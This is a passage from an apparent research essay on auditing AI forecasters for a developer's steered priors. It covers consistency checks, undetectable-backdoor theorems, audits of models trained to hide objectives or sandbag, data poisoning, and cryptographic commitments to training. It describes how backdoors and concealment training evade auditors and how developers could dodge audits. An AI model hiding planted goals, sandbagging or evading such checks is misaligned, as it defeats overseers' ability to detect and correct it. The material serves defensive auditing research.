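Forecasts of real events show similar overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model 568 questions whose outcomes were known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Averaging three forecasts whose errors are equally variable and correlated at 0.77 leaves 85% of a single forecast's error variance, compared with 33% if the errors are independent.

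This correlation probably overstates how much bias the models share, because Spiro measured all three against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who always answered close to 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common. Spiro lists overlapping training text, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible causes but did not test them separately, so shared text is a plausible but unproven reason for models to err together.

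*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on 113 forecasting questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar predictions, while Grok 4 and a model fine-tuned for forecasting differed more. The researchers then looked for the best combination of five forecasts, using a scale on which always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but excluding it lowered the best score by about 1.7 points. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The sample is small, but it suggests that an auditor should sometimes prefer a less accurate predictor that makes different mistakes.

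The problem also affects models that forecast Covid-19. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined 28 models that contributed to a shared set of forecasts. Averaging them improved accuracy by 34%, but would have improved it by 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated.

### The laws of probability

An auditor can also check a predictor's answers against one another. The probabilities of harm and of no harm must add up to 1, and losing at least a fifth of the harvest cannot be more probable than losing at least a tenth. Anyone whose probabilities break these rules can be led to accept what philosophers call a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

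These checks can expose a maker who changed one answer without changing the related ones, but they cannot expose a steered prior, because applying Bayes' rule correctly to any prior gives consistent probabilities. Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2026 specification that if a plausible rationale does not support its conclusion, it must break the consistency constraints, so training would penalise it. Their argument applies to a network that departs from its posterior. Under a prior that favours T1 (the release is harmless) by 99 to 1, the rationale does support the low estimate of harm.

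A maker who changed individual answers could also repair the resulting inconsistencies. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) studied a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 that often gave inconsistent answers to related questions. They removed every violation they measured by replacing its answers with nearby consistent ones. They also trained a second model to reconcile the answers using the forecaster's reasoning, which removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency and improved the forecasts' accuracy score by 9.3%. Self-training can also make a language model's probabilities more coherent, according to earlier work cited in *Revealed Rationality* (2026).

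Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) points out that answering 50% to every question passes several of its ten checks. On questions from forecasting sites, models that did better on a check of conditional probabilities also tended to forecast more accurately (a correlation of 0.92). But adjusting a model's answers to satisfy a particular check did not reliably make its forecasts more accurate.

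Ordinary models often fail consistency checks, so a failure doesn't prove steering. Paleka and colleagues counted a violation as serious if it was at least as bad as giving a statement 50% and its negation 60%. On the forecasting-site questions, OpenAI's o1-mini had serious violations in 58% of the pairs of a statement and its negation. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two simple checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for outcomes that imply each other.

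Some of the difference between such results may come from how the auditor asks the questions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats consistency within one chat as a weaker requirement than consistency across separate sessions. In a single chat, a model can adjust each answer to fit the earlier ones, so an auditor looking for altered answers should ask each question in a new session.

### Asking about each rival hypothesis

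A more informative approach is to ask what would happen if each rival hypothesis were true. If T1 and T2 (the release does harm) are the only hypotheses that matter, the probability of any event X must satisfy

P(X) = P(T1) × P(X given T1) + P(T2) × P(X given T2).

The auditor asks for all five probabilities in separate sessions. Suppose X is a failed harvest after the release. In the baseline, X has a probability of 80% under T2 and zero under T1. The table shows three ways a maker could lower the direct answer from 40% to 0.8%.

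| Predictor | P(T2) | Failed harvest if T2 | Failed harvest if T1 | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Weights changed | 1% | 80% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Consequences changed | 50% | 1.6% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Only the direct answer changed | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0.8% |

The predictor with altered weights passes every consistency check, but its answers show exactly where it disagrees with the baseline. If the regulator accepts the predictor's conditional answers, it can replace the 1% with its own probability for T2 and recalculate the risk. The steering then has no effect on the decision, even if nobody can prove that the 1% was dishonest. If the disagreement is about consequences instead, soil scientists may be able to settle it using other cases of soil damage. In the last row, the direct answer contradicts the 40% that the other answers imply.

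Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran this kind of check on seven current language models, with Scientist AI in mind. In one set of questions, a model read news reports on whether a factory would close, along with the sources' track records. It then gave the probability of closure, the probability that a particular source was careful, and the probability of closure if a reliable check had shown that source to be careful or careless. Potash compared the model's direct answer about closure with the probability implied by its other answers.

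The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. On the log-odds scale Potash used, the contradiction in the last row of the table is more than 30 times as large as either model's average gap. Such an alteration would be easy to spot in a predictor that is normally this consistent. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so a contradiction from one of them would be weaker evidence of tampering.

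A large gap suggests that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which answer to trust. When the gap was large, the answer implied by the parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 38% for DeepSeek. Potash's questions used short, mostly invented records with known correct probabilities, and models may be less consistent about real scientific disputes.

A steered predictor could pass this test without revealing its weights only if it left T2 out or the auditor didn't think of T2. If the predictor gives T2 a probability of zero, its answers conditional on T2 could be anything. The auditor could help expose the omission by asking how likely harm would be if, hypothetically, 60 plots at 5 grams all showed damage. As in the earlier drought example, that evidence would overcome a very low prior for T2 but not a prior of zero, so a low answer would suggest that T2 was missing.

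This kind of question works only if the predictor updates properly on imagined evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) discusses a related requirement called the martingale property, which says that a predictor's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to give after seeing new data. It reports that an earlier study found that language models violate this property even in simple simulated cases. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models followed Bayes' rule more closely, so such questions may become more useful as models improve.

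### Making a silent question testable

An experiment can sometimes turn a data-silent query into an ordinary one. The auditor might test the bacterium at 10 grams in a sealed greenhouse, where damage would be certain under T2 and impossible under T1. The baseline predictor gives damage a probability of 50%, and the steered predictor, with its 99-to-1 prior, gives it 1%. If damage appears, the baseline predictor loses 1 bit and the steered one loses 6.6 bits. If no damage appears, the baseline predictor still loses 1 bit, but the steered one loses only 0.01 bits.

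One surprising result would not prove bad faith, because an honest predictor with the same prior would score just as badly, but several would be stronger evidence. Suppose the predictor gave each of ten unrelated products a 1% chance of causing harm, and the auditor's tests find that three of them do. If the estimates were right, the probability of at least three harmful products would be about 1 in 9,000. The predictor is clearly overconfident, and the sign test can help show whether its mistakes favour the maker.

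Auditors should not rely on the predictor to choose the experiments, since a steered prior makes the most useful ones look pointless. They could instead record its answers to a long list of silent questions and test a few at random. An unpublished trial that the maker has never seen could serve the same purpose at lower cost, but only until the results become public.

A maker who wanted a steered predictor to pass would have to guess which questions the auditor could test and steer only the answers to the others. The questions the auditor couldn't test might include the effects of releasing an organism across a whole region, or harms so rare that an experiment would need millions of subjects. A greenhouse trial may also lack the soil species through which damage would spread, so a harmful product could pass the trial and make a steered predictor look accurate.

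## Inspecting the model and its training record

When no experiment can test an answer, an auditor may need to see how the developer produced it. This requires access to the network's weights (its numerical parameters), the training code and the data. Such access helps a great deal in some cases, but there are mathematical limits on what even complete access can reveal.

### Planted behaviour that no efficient test finds

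*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how a company hired to train a bank's loan-approval network could plant a backdoor in it. Changing the last few digits of the requested amount in a secret way would then get any application approved. Tests on held-out data would not reveal the backdoor, because ordinary applications almost never contain the secret change.

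"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two theorems about networks that sort inputs into two classes. The first applies to any training method, but assumes that the auditor can only send in inputs and read the outputs. Like most of modern cryptography, it also assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Under these assumptions, a developer can add a backdoor so that no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered network and the original differ.

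In the second theorem, the auditor also has the weights and the training data. This theorem covers only certain networks with a single hidden layer, where the training method draws the first set of weights at random. The developer runs the declared method on the declared data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor would have to solve problems that mathematicians believe no efficient algorithm can solve to distinguish the result from an honest network. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this limit on detection to a restricted class of deep networks, where even unlimited computing power would barely help.

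These theorems mean that an auditor who searches thoroughly and finds no backdoor has not proved that there is none. They do not show that every network can contain a backdoor that someone with its weights cannot find.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

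They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program calculate

(x + u) + (y − u).

This takes three additions, and the program gets all three right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats the calculation many times with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly correct, even if the program always gets x + y wrong when given it directly.

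The same approach works for a network that is accurate on average, if the true answers follow a regular enough pattern. The user does not need the network's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the approach works for several patterns, including answers close to a linear function of the inputs. They describe the results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day protect real systems.

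Other defences are easier to defeat. The 2022 paper considers adding random noise to each input, which disrupts the backdoor if the noise is much larger than the secret change, but a developer who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change. Further training may not help either, because the paper shows how to rebuild any network so that it gives the same outputs but standard training no longer alters it.

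A defender could also check each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a defender who predicts the network's answer to an input from its answers to other inputs, and flags the input if the actual answer differs. With unlimited computing power, this works if the network belongs to a simple enough class and the developer has altered few enough answers. However, the proof requires the input that triggers the backdoor to be random, and defence is impossible in the paper's setting if the attacker can choose it. Someone steering a predictor would normally choose which question to steer, so the guarantee does not apply.

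### Secret inputs and openly stated questions

A backdoor is hard to find because the auditor does not know which inputs trigger it. If one input in a trillion does, a million random tests have only a one-in-a-million chance of finding one. A tilted prior, by contrast, changes the answer to a question anyone can ask. In the bacterium example, the steered predictor puts the probability of harm at 1% whether a customer or an auditor asks. A single query would distinguish it from an otherwise identical predictor with the baseline prior, so the theorems about undetectable backdoors do not apply to this kind of steering.

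An auditor who can build the second predictor can therefore find the tilt more easily. Proving that the tilt is dishonest is harder, because a developer can defend a 99-to-1 prior as a sincere scientific judgement, whereas a secret change that gets any loan approved has no innocent explanation.

Methods for removing backdoors do not help much with a tilted prior. They correct a wrong answer by using the network's right answers to other inputs. A predictor may be right about every density up to 1 gram, but those answers do not show whether T1 (the release is harmless) or T2 (it does harm) is true at 10 grams.

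A developer could also combine the two methods by building a predictor that gives the baseline answer unless the query contains a phrase that only customers' software adds. An auditor could guard against this by rerunning real queries from the customers' logs instead of writing new ones.

### Audits of models with planted behaviour

Researchers have practised auditing on models trained to have a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers in which three of four teams found such an objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers.

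Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours and was then trained not to reveal it when asked. An AI agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. The table shows how often the agent succeeded with chat alone and with one extra tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
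|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up conversations, and the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the opening words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not read the model's internal activity. Tools that do read it helped only with some models, and on average they made the agent slightly less successful against models with the stronger concealment training. Agents often failed to interpret what the tools found. In one case, a tool found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent did not realize that the model was faking solutions to them.

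Two of the planted behaviours resemble steering: a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and scepticism about AI regulation when discussing particular laws. In one of the models with the planted scepticism, the agent found the behaviour in only 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, 8 with a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable features, and 14 with a second network that describes that activity in words. But two of the helper-model tools did better, with 15 each.

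Newer tools may make access to the weights more valuable. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a success rate of 83% to 91% with an improved way of changing internal activity, compared with 35% to 39% for the original tool. These results cover only the easier models to audit, which learned their behaviour from documents describing it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes retraining a small part of the network on a fixed set of examples. In controlled tests, this brought out hidden behaviours without the auditor knowing what triggered them, but the paper leaves comparison with other methods to future work.

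Auditors can also suspect honest models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic examined five models, including two that opponents had trained to hide their abilities. After spending 160 person-hours studying the models' answers and internal activity, the auditors had classified only one correctly. They missed one of the two models hiding their abilities and suspected all three honest ones. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they had classified two correctly, the same number they would have got right by suspecting every model.

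Training the models on a single correct answer restored their hidden abilities. This training sometimes improved honest models too, so it was better for removing the problem than for detecting it. An auditor cannot use it on a data-silent query, because nobody has a correct answer to train on.

Knowing who benefits may make an audit easier. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts that would help one politician, but only when users already held extreme views. None of their five fixed questioning methods revealed this until the auditor knew which politician to ask about. Even then, the highest success rate for any method on any of the main models was 17%. Auditors of a commercial predictor have an obvious suspect, since its maker is often the party that would benefit.

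All these audits look for behaviour that further training added to an existing model. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that such narrow training may leave unusually clear traces. If a developer instead steers the prior from the start, the predictor has no separate hidden objective, and its predictions accurately reflect its posterior. An auditor looking for such an objective could correctly conclude that there is none and still miss the steering.

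### Tracing an answer to the training records

If the developer planted records, the auditor may be able to find them in the training data. Lamerton and Roger had a language model read 100 random conversations from each of several datasets and rate how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was.

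Those conversations encouraged violence or sabotage, so they were easier to recognise than a false report of an undamaged plot. Random sampling also fails when the poisoned share is very small. At 0.00016%, the share in the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, a sample of 100 records would contain a poisoned one in only about one of every 6,000 audits.

Tracing works in the opposite direction, from a suspicious answer to the records that influenced it. For a predictor with explicit hypotheses, Naveiro and colleagues give a formula that an attacker can use to choose which records to delete, and point out that an auditor can use the same calculations. Let h be the answer that each hypothesis gives to the query, and L(i) the probability it gives to record i. Adding one more copy of that record changes the predictor's answer by approximately

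Cov(h, ln L(i)),

where Cov is the covariance, calculated with the hypotheses' posterior weights. It is positive if the hypotheses that fit the record better also tend to give higher answers.

In the bacterium example, T1 and T2 fit every trial at up to 1 gram equally well, so the covariance for each trial is zero. An undamaged plot at 10 grams is half as likely under T2 as under T1. If the two start at even odds, the covariance for that plot is −0.17, close to the actual fall in the probability of harm from 50% to 33%. If no record influences an answer, even in combination with others, the auditor knows that the answer came from the prior.

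An auditor who measures the influence of records one at a time can underestimate their combined effect. With seven invented plots in the data, the predicted probability of harm is 0.8%. Removing any one plot raises it only to 1.5%, but removing all seven restores it to 50%. The auditor could avoid this problem by measuring influence in log-odds, where each plot contributes one bit, or by removing related records together.

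This calculation requires samples from the posterior over the hypotheses. An ordinary neural network has only one set of weights, so an auditor would have to approximate each record's influence or retrain the network without that record.

### Comparing versions and retraining

If the developer has kept earlier versions of a network, an auditor can ask each one the same question and find out when the answer changed. If the probability of harm fell from 50% to 1% during fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning data contained nothing about soil or bacteria, the auditor would have good reason to investigate that stage. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, and identified the subject of the fine-tuning data better than agents that only questioned the model.

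Average differences between versions are less useful. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, training the secret loyalty into the main models changed their predictions on ordinary conversations by less than 0.009 bits per token (a word or part of a word). So the auditor has to compare versions on the questions where someone might want to steer the answer.

An auditor can retrain the network to check whether the developer followed the declared recipe, meaning the code, data and settings that supposedly produced it. Suppose the auditor runs the recipe ten times with different seeds, and the log-odds of harm average zero (a probability of 50%) with a standard deviation of half a bit. If the released network puts the probability of harm at 1%, it is 6.6 bits below the average, or 13 standard deviations. The developer almost certainly did something the recipe leaves out.

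A developer who trained twenty networks and released the one with the lowest estimate would be much harder to catch. If the log-odds follow a bell curve, the lowest of twenty is typically about 1.9 standard deviations below the average. In this example, the lowest estimate would be about 34%, which would not look unusual.

Retraining also reproduces any steering already in the recipe. If the declared code gives T1 a 99-to-1 advantage, every new network will output about 1%, leaving no gap to measure. To find the effect of the prior, the auditor has to replace it with the baseline, retrain and compare the outputs.

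The random numbers need similar care. In the second theorem on backdoors, the developer follows the recipe exactly, so rerunning it with the developer's random numbers would recreate the backdoor. A cryptographic proof that the developer followed the recipe would not rule out the backdoor either, unless it also covered the random numbers. If the auditor retrains with new random numbers and the customer uses the new network, the backdoor is gone, even though no efficient test could show that the old network had one. However, someone then has to pay for the training twice.

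### Reading a predictor with explicit hypotheses

Scientist AI would give an auditor more to read than an ordinary network does, including the prior in its training code and the statements its Explainer proposes.

If the predictor also reported how well each hypothesis fits each record, an auditor could separate the prior's contribution from the data's. The table separates the two for the bacterium, with the log-odds of harm in bits.

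| Contribution | Baseline | Steered prior | Invented plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0 | −6.6 | 0 |
| Trials at up to 1 gram | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plots at 10 grams | No data | No data | −7 |
| Total | 0 | −6.6 | −7 |
| Probability of harm | 50% | 1% | 0.8% |

The last two predictors give almost the same answer, but the table shows the auditor what to check in each case. In one, the developer has to justify the prior, and in the other, the auditor can ask for the original records of the seven plots.

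A real system would not produce such a table automatically. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, the network only approximates the posterior, so the weight it gives to T2 may differ from the one implied by the prior in the code. When the network answers directly, without the Explainer, it produces no statements to read. The prior also doesn't show which hypotheses the Explainer will fail to propose.

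A readable statement can still mislead because, as Bengio and colleagues specify, its meaning depends on the broader pattern of evidence as well as its wording. The statement "the release causes harm" might actually mean that somebody records harm, as in the earlier example of the two harm variables.

An auditor can test part of this on problems small enough to calculate the exact posterior. If the probabilities the network assigns to the hypotheses match the calculation on hundreds of such problems, including some where the data favour neither side, its explanations become more credible. The match might still fail on a large scientific question, where nobody can do the exact calculation.

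## Committing to priors and hypothesis spaces in advance

Tests and inspections check a finished predictor for steering. A developer could instead publish its prior and hypothesis space before it knows how to exploit them, and later prove that it kept to them. Drug regulators already ask for something similar, and cryptographers are building tools that could make this possible for neural networks.

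### What to fix, and when

A full commitment covers the language for describing hypotheses, the prior, the list of training data, the training recipe and the rule for adding hypotheses later. The developer can steer the AI's predictions through any of these that it leaves open. The table shows how, using the bacterium example. In that example, T1 (the release is harmless) and T2 (the release does harm) both fit every trial at up to 1 gram, and the baseline puts the probability of harm at 50%.

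| Choice left open | What the developer can do later | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis language | Pick a language in which T2 takes 7 bits more than T1 | 0.8% |
| Prior | Make the damage threshold uniform from 1 to 1,000 grams | 0.9% |
| Data list | Of eleven plots at 10 grams, list the seven undamaged ones and omit the four damaged ones | 0.8% |
| Training recipe | Train twenty networks with different seeds and release the one with the lowest estimate | About 34% |
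| Rule for new hypotheses | Add ten variants of T1, each with as much weight as T2 | 8% |

The third row assumes, as before, that T1 rules out damage at 10 grams, so the full list would make harm certain. The fourth row assumes that the seed typically shifts the log-odds by half a bit. The commitment should also record what each hypothesis predicts, what counts as harm and when the guardrail blocks an action, because otherwise the developer could keep its prior and redefine the question.

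The developer should commit to a prior and hypothesis space before it sees the data, because someone who knows the results can reverse an answer with a tiny change to the prior. It should also commit before anyone knows which query will matter. A developer that knows its customer wants to release a particular bacterium can bias the prior on that one question. If any of a thousand products might matter, it has to bias the prior on all of them, and an auditor can detect that more easily by testing a few at random.

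### Bayesian drug trials

A company that analyses a drug trial with Bayes' rule has to choose a prior for the drug's effect, and an optimistic prior could help a weak drug get approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addressed this in a draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026).

FDA asks companies to put the full prior in the trial protocol, justify its assumptions and submit it before the trial starts. A company that bases its prior on earlier studies should set the criteria for choosing them before it searches for them. It should also describe any studies it left out, explain why, and consider evidence that the drug may not work. In some cases, FDA suggests deciding how to use earlier trials while still blinded to their results. Similarly, an AI developer working with existing records could fix its rules for selecting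 them before opening them.

The company also defines success in advance, usually in the form

P(d > a) > c,

where d is the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the probability required.

FDA also wants companies to measure the prior's influence. One measure is the effective sample size, the number of patients whose data would carry as much information as the prior. In the valve example, the prior with *a* set to 1 and *b* to 89 counts as much as 90 tests, compared with ten real ones, and a reviewer would probably question it. An auditor could apply the same measure to the bacterium. If each undamaged plot at 10 grams doubles the odds in favour of T1, a 99-to-1 prior has the same effect as observing between six and seven undamaged plots. A regulator may find a number of plots easier to judge than a ratio of prior weights.

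Some of the safeguards in the draft would work less well on data-silent queries. FDA describes priors that rely less on earlier studies when the new results disagree with them. Results from trials at 1 gram are consistent with every split between T1 and T2, so they would not reduce the tilt of such a prior. FDA also warns that even a prior meant to be uninformative can have a large effect when the data provide little information about a quantity. It asks companies to plan analyses under a range of reasonable priors and report how the conclusions change.

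A drug trial has one main question, which the company knows when it chooses the prior, so the main safeguard against a prior that favors its drug is the FDA's review. A general predictor may face thousands of questions that nobody anticipated, and no reviewer could examine what its prior implies for each of them.

The guidance is not binding, even on FDA. Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Issues Guidance on Modernizing Statistical Methods for Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that the comment period ran until 13 March 2026. In February, FDA's page labelled the document a draft, not for implementation. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization was concerned that companies could find parts of the draft too burdensome, including those on specifying and documenting priors.

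### Whether advance plans change reported results

Researchers have more experience with pre-registration, publishing a study's plan before collecting the data. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Researchers began to register these trials around 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Medical practice also changed over those years, so registration may explain only part of the fall.

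Anne Scheel and colleagues found a similar gap in psychology in 2021. They compared ordinary papers with registered reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may prefer registered reports for riskier ideas, which would explain some of the difference.

Researchers often depart from their plans. Aline Claesen and colleagues checked 27 pre-registered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* and found only two with no departures. Nine of the others disclosed none of their departures. A departure can be reasonable, but readers may not learn about it unless somebody compares the paper with the plan.

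In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), Jake Hofman and colleagues proposed a short registration form for researchers who build predictive models, because they were worried about choices made after seeing the data and accidental reuse of test data. For a Bayesian predictor, such a form would also need to cover the prior and the hypothesis space.

### Publishing a hash

A developer may not want competitors to read its prior and code. It can still commit to them by publishing a hash, a short string that a standard program calculates from a file:

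1. The developer puts the prior, the hypothesis language, the data list, the recipe and the revision rules into one file, and adds a long random number.
2. It calculates the file's hash and publishes it somewhere that records the date.
3. It builds the predictor.
4. It later shows the file to an auditor, who recalculates the hash and compares the two.

Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a competitor who knew everything in the file except the tilt, and knew the tilt was a whole number from 1 to 1,000, could hash all 1,000 versions and see which one matched.

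The developer can also commit to each training record. It hashes every record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. To prove later that a record was on the list, it reveals that record and one hash from each level. For a billion records, that takes about 30 hashes and exposes none of the other records.

A matching hash proves that the file existed when the hash was published and has not changed since, but not that the developer used it to build the predictor.

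### Proving that the network came from the declared recipe

An auditor could check this by repeating the training, but that roughly doubles the computation. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a less demanding method based on spot checks. Each time training updates the network, a recording program stores a hash of the data used and short fingerprints of the parameters before and after. Each entry depends on the one before it, so nobody can replace an entry without breaking the chain. The program also repeats a random sample of the updates to check that the declared data and procedure give the recorded result.

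Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Checking 1% of the updates almost always detected data tampering on the scale that earlier studies had found effective for poisoning. Steering the answer to one obscure question might take much less tampering. If each undeclared update has an independent 1% chance of being checked, a developer who makes 500 of them has a 0.7% chance of escaping detection, but one who makes ten has a 90% chance.

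The practical version of the method also assumes that the trainer cannot forge or modify part of the recording program, even though it runs on the trainer's own computers.

### Keeping the data private

A zero-knowledge proof can avoid that assumption. It lets an auditor verify that a statement is true without learning the private information behind it. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) explain in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that existing proofs of training cover the whole process, from the committed data and a random seed to the final model.

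*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how such proofs work. The developer commits to the data and the parameters, and rewrites each training step as equations between whole numbers. It must then show that it knows values that satisfy all the equations and match its commitments. Much of a network's computation consists of long sums. To check a sum of about a billion terms, the auditor sends 30 random challenges, and each answer halves the remaining problem. A developer who claimed a false total would almost certainly fail the check.

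The auditor can usually check a proof within seconds, but producing one is slow. The table lists some of the largest models and the resources that researchers have reported using. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison.

| System | What it shows | Largest model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Witnesses | Spot checks support the declared data and procedure | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more training time |
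| VeriLoRA | A fine-tuning step followed the declared procedure | 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds per step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters |
| zkLLMPoT | A committed network achieves a stated score | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations on a short test |
| zkLLM | An output came from a committed network | 13 billion | Just under 15 minutes for one pass through the network |

According to Xia and colleagues, proving a fine-tuning step with VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself, even though the step changes only a small set of added parameters. At 249 seconds each, proofs for 1,000 steps would take almost three days. Training a large model from scratch takes many more steps, and each changes the whole network. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that such proofs could nevertheless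 work for the most advanced models.

zkLLMPoT avoids the cost of proving the training by proving a result instead. In the procedure that Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, propose, the developer commits to the finished network, and only then does the auditor choose the test questions. The developer proves the network's score without revealing its parameters. This would not show which prior the developer used. It could, however, help to solve a problem with testing answers, which is that the auditor cannot tell whether customers use the same predictor. If the developer also attached a proof like zkLLM's to each customer's answer, everyone could check that the answers came from the same committed network. Fifteen minutes per answer might be acceptable for a decision about a reactor, but not for a guardrail that has to check every action of a busy AI agent.

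Some systems also let auditors ask about the hidden data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer proves that training produced the committed weights and later answers auditors' questions with more proofs. An auditor might ask how many of the records about the bacterium came from its manufacturer. Under the scheme in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a proof fails if the developer uses a forbidden record, skips an update or exceeds a declared quota, so a developer could commit to a limit on how much data one supplier provides.

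*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs hide the data but not the training procedure, because the procedure is part of what the auditor checks. If the prior were written into that procedure, it would become public too. Auditors would welcome this, but it may discourage developers who regard their methods as trade secrets.

No proof of training can show that a committed record is true, so the seven invented plots would pass as easily as real ones. The developer also has to give up control of the random seed. Otherwise, it could try twenty seeds before committing to one. One way to prevent this is to derive the seed from the published hash and the numbers drawn in a later public lottery.

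### Several commitments, one revealed

Committing to a prior or hypothesis space in advance does not make the choice neutral. A developer that commits to a 99-to-1 prior in favour of T1 can prove that it never changed the prior, but the answer will still be 1%.

A developer can also commit to many priors and reveal only the most convenient one. Suppose auditors plan to test whether ten products are harmful. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of results. If the developer publishes hashes of 1,024 priors, each predicting a different set, one of them will match all ten results. If it reveals only that prior, it appears to have made a prediction that had a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right by guesswork.

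A developer could make many commitments and reveal only the one that predicted best. Ten correct yes-or-no predictions provide 10 bits of evidence against random guessing, but choosing the best of N commitments can remove up to log₂ N of those bits, so choosing from 1,024 can remove all 10. A public registry could prevent this by requiring every developer to file its commitments under its own name and to open all of them by a fixed date.

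Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients. A regulator could enforce registration of predictors in the same way, by refusing to consider answers from unregistered ones.

Developers might still register through shell companies, or try out many priors in private and register only the one they like. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing all information that enters or leaves a data centre. Such records might help inspectors find concealed training runs. The records would not reveal calculations done elsewhere, though, and a developer can work out on paper what each split between T1 and T2 implies for the release.

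### Priors from opposed parties

A regulator could take the choice of prior away from the developer by asking parties with opposed interests to each commit to one. Suppose the manufacturer chooses odds of 99 to 1 in favour of T1, and an environmental group chooses 9 to 1 in favour of T2. The probability of harm is then 1% under the manufacturer's prior and 90% under the group's, an average of 45.5%.

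How much each party can gain by exaggerating depends on how the regulator combines the answers. If the regulator averages the probabilities, the manufacturer cannot bring the result below 45%, half of the group's answer of 90%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 23%, and the manufacturer could lower that to 0.3% by choosing odds of a million to one against.

Mixing the two priors before training would be riskier. A predictor with a mixed prior gives more weight to whichever of the two better predicted the data. Suppose the manufacturer knew the trial results and put half its prior weight on T1, while the group left the combined weight of T1 and T2 at its baseline. The mixed predictor would then put the probability of harm at about two in a million. The regulator can prevent this by calculating each prior's answer separately and fixing the weight of each answer in advance.

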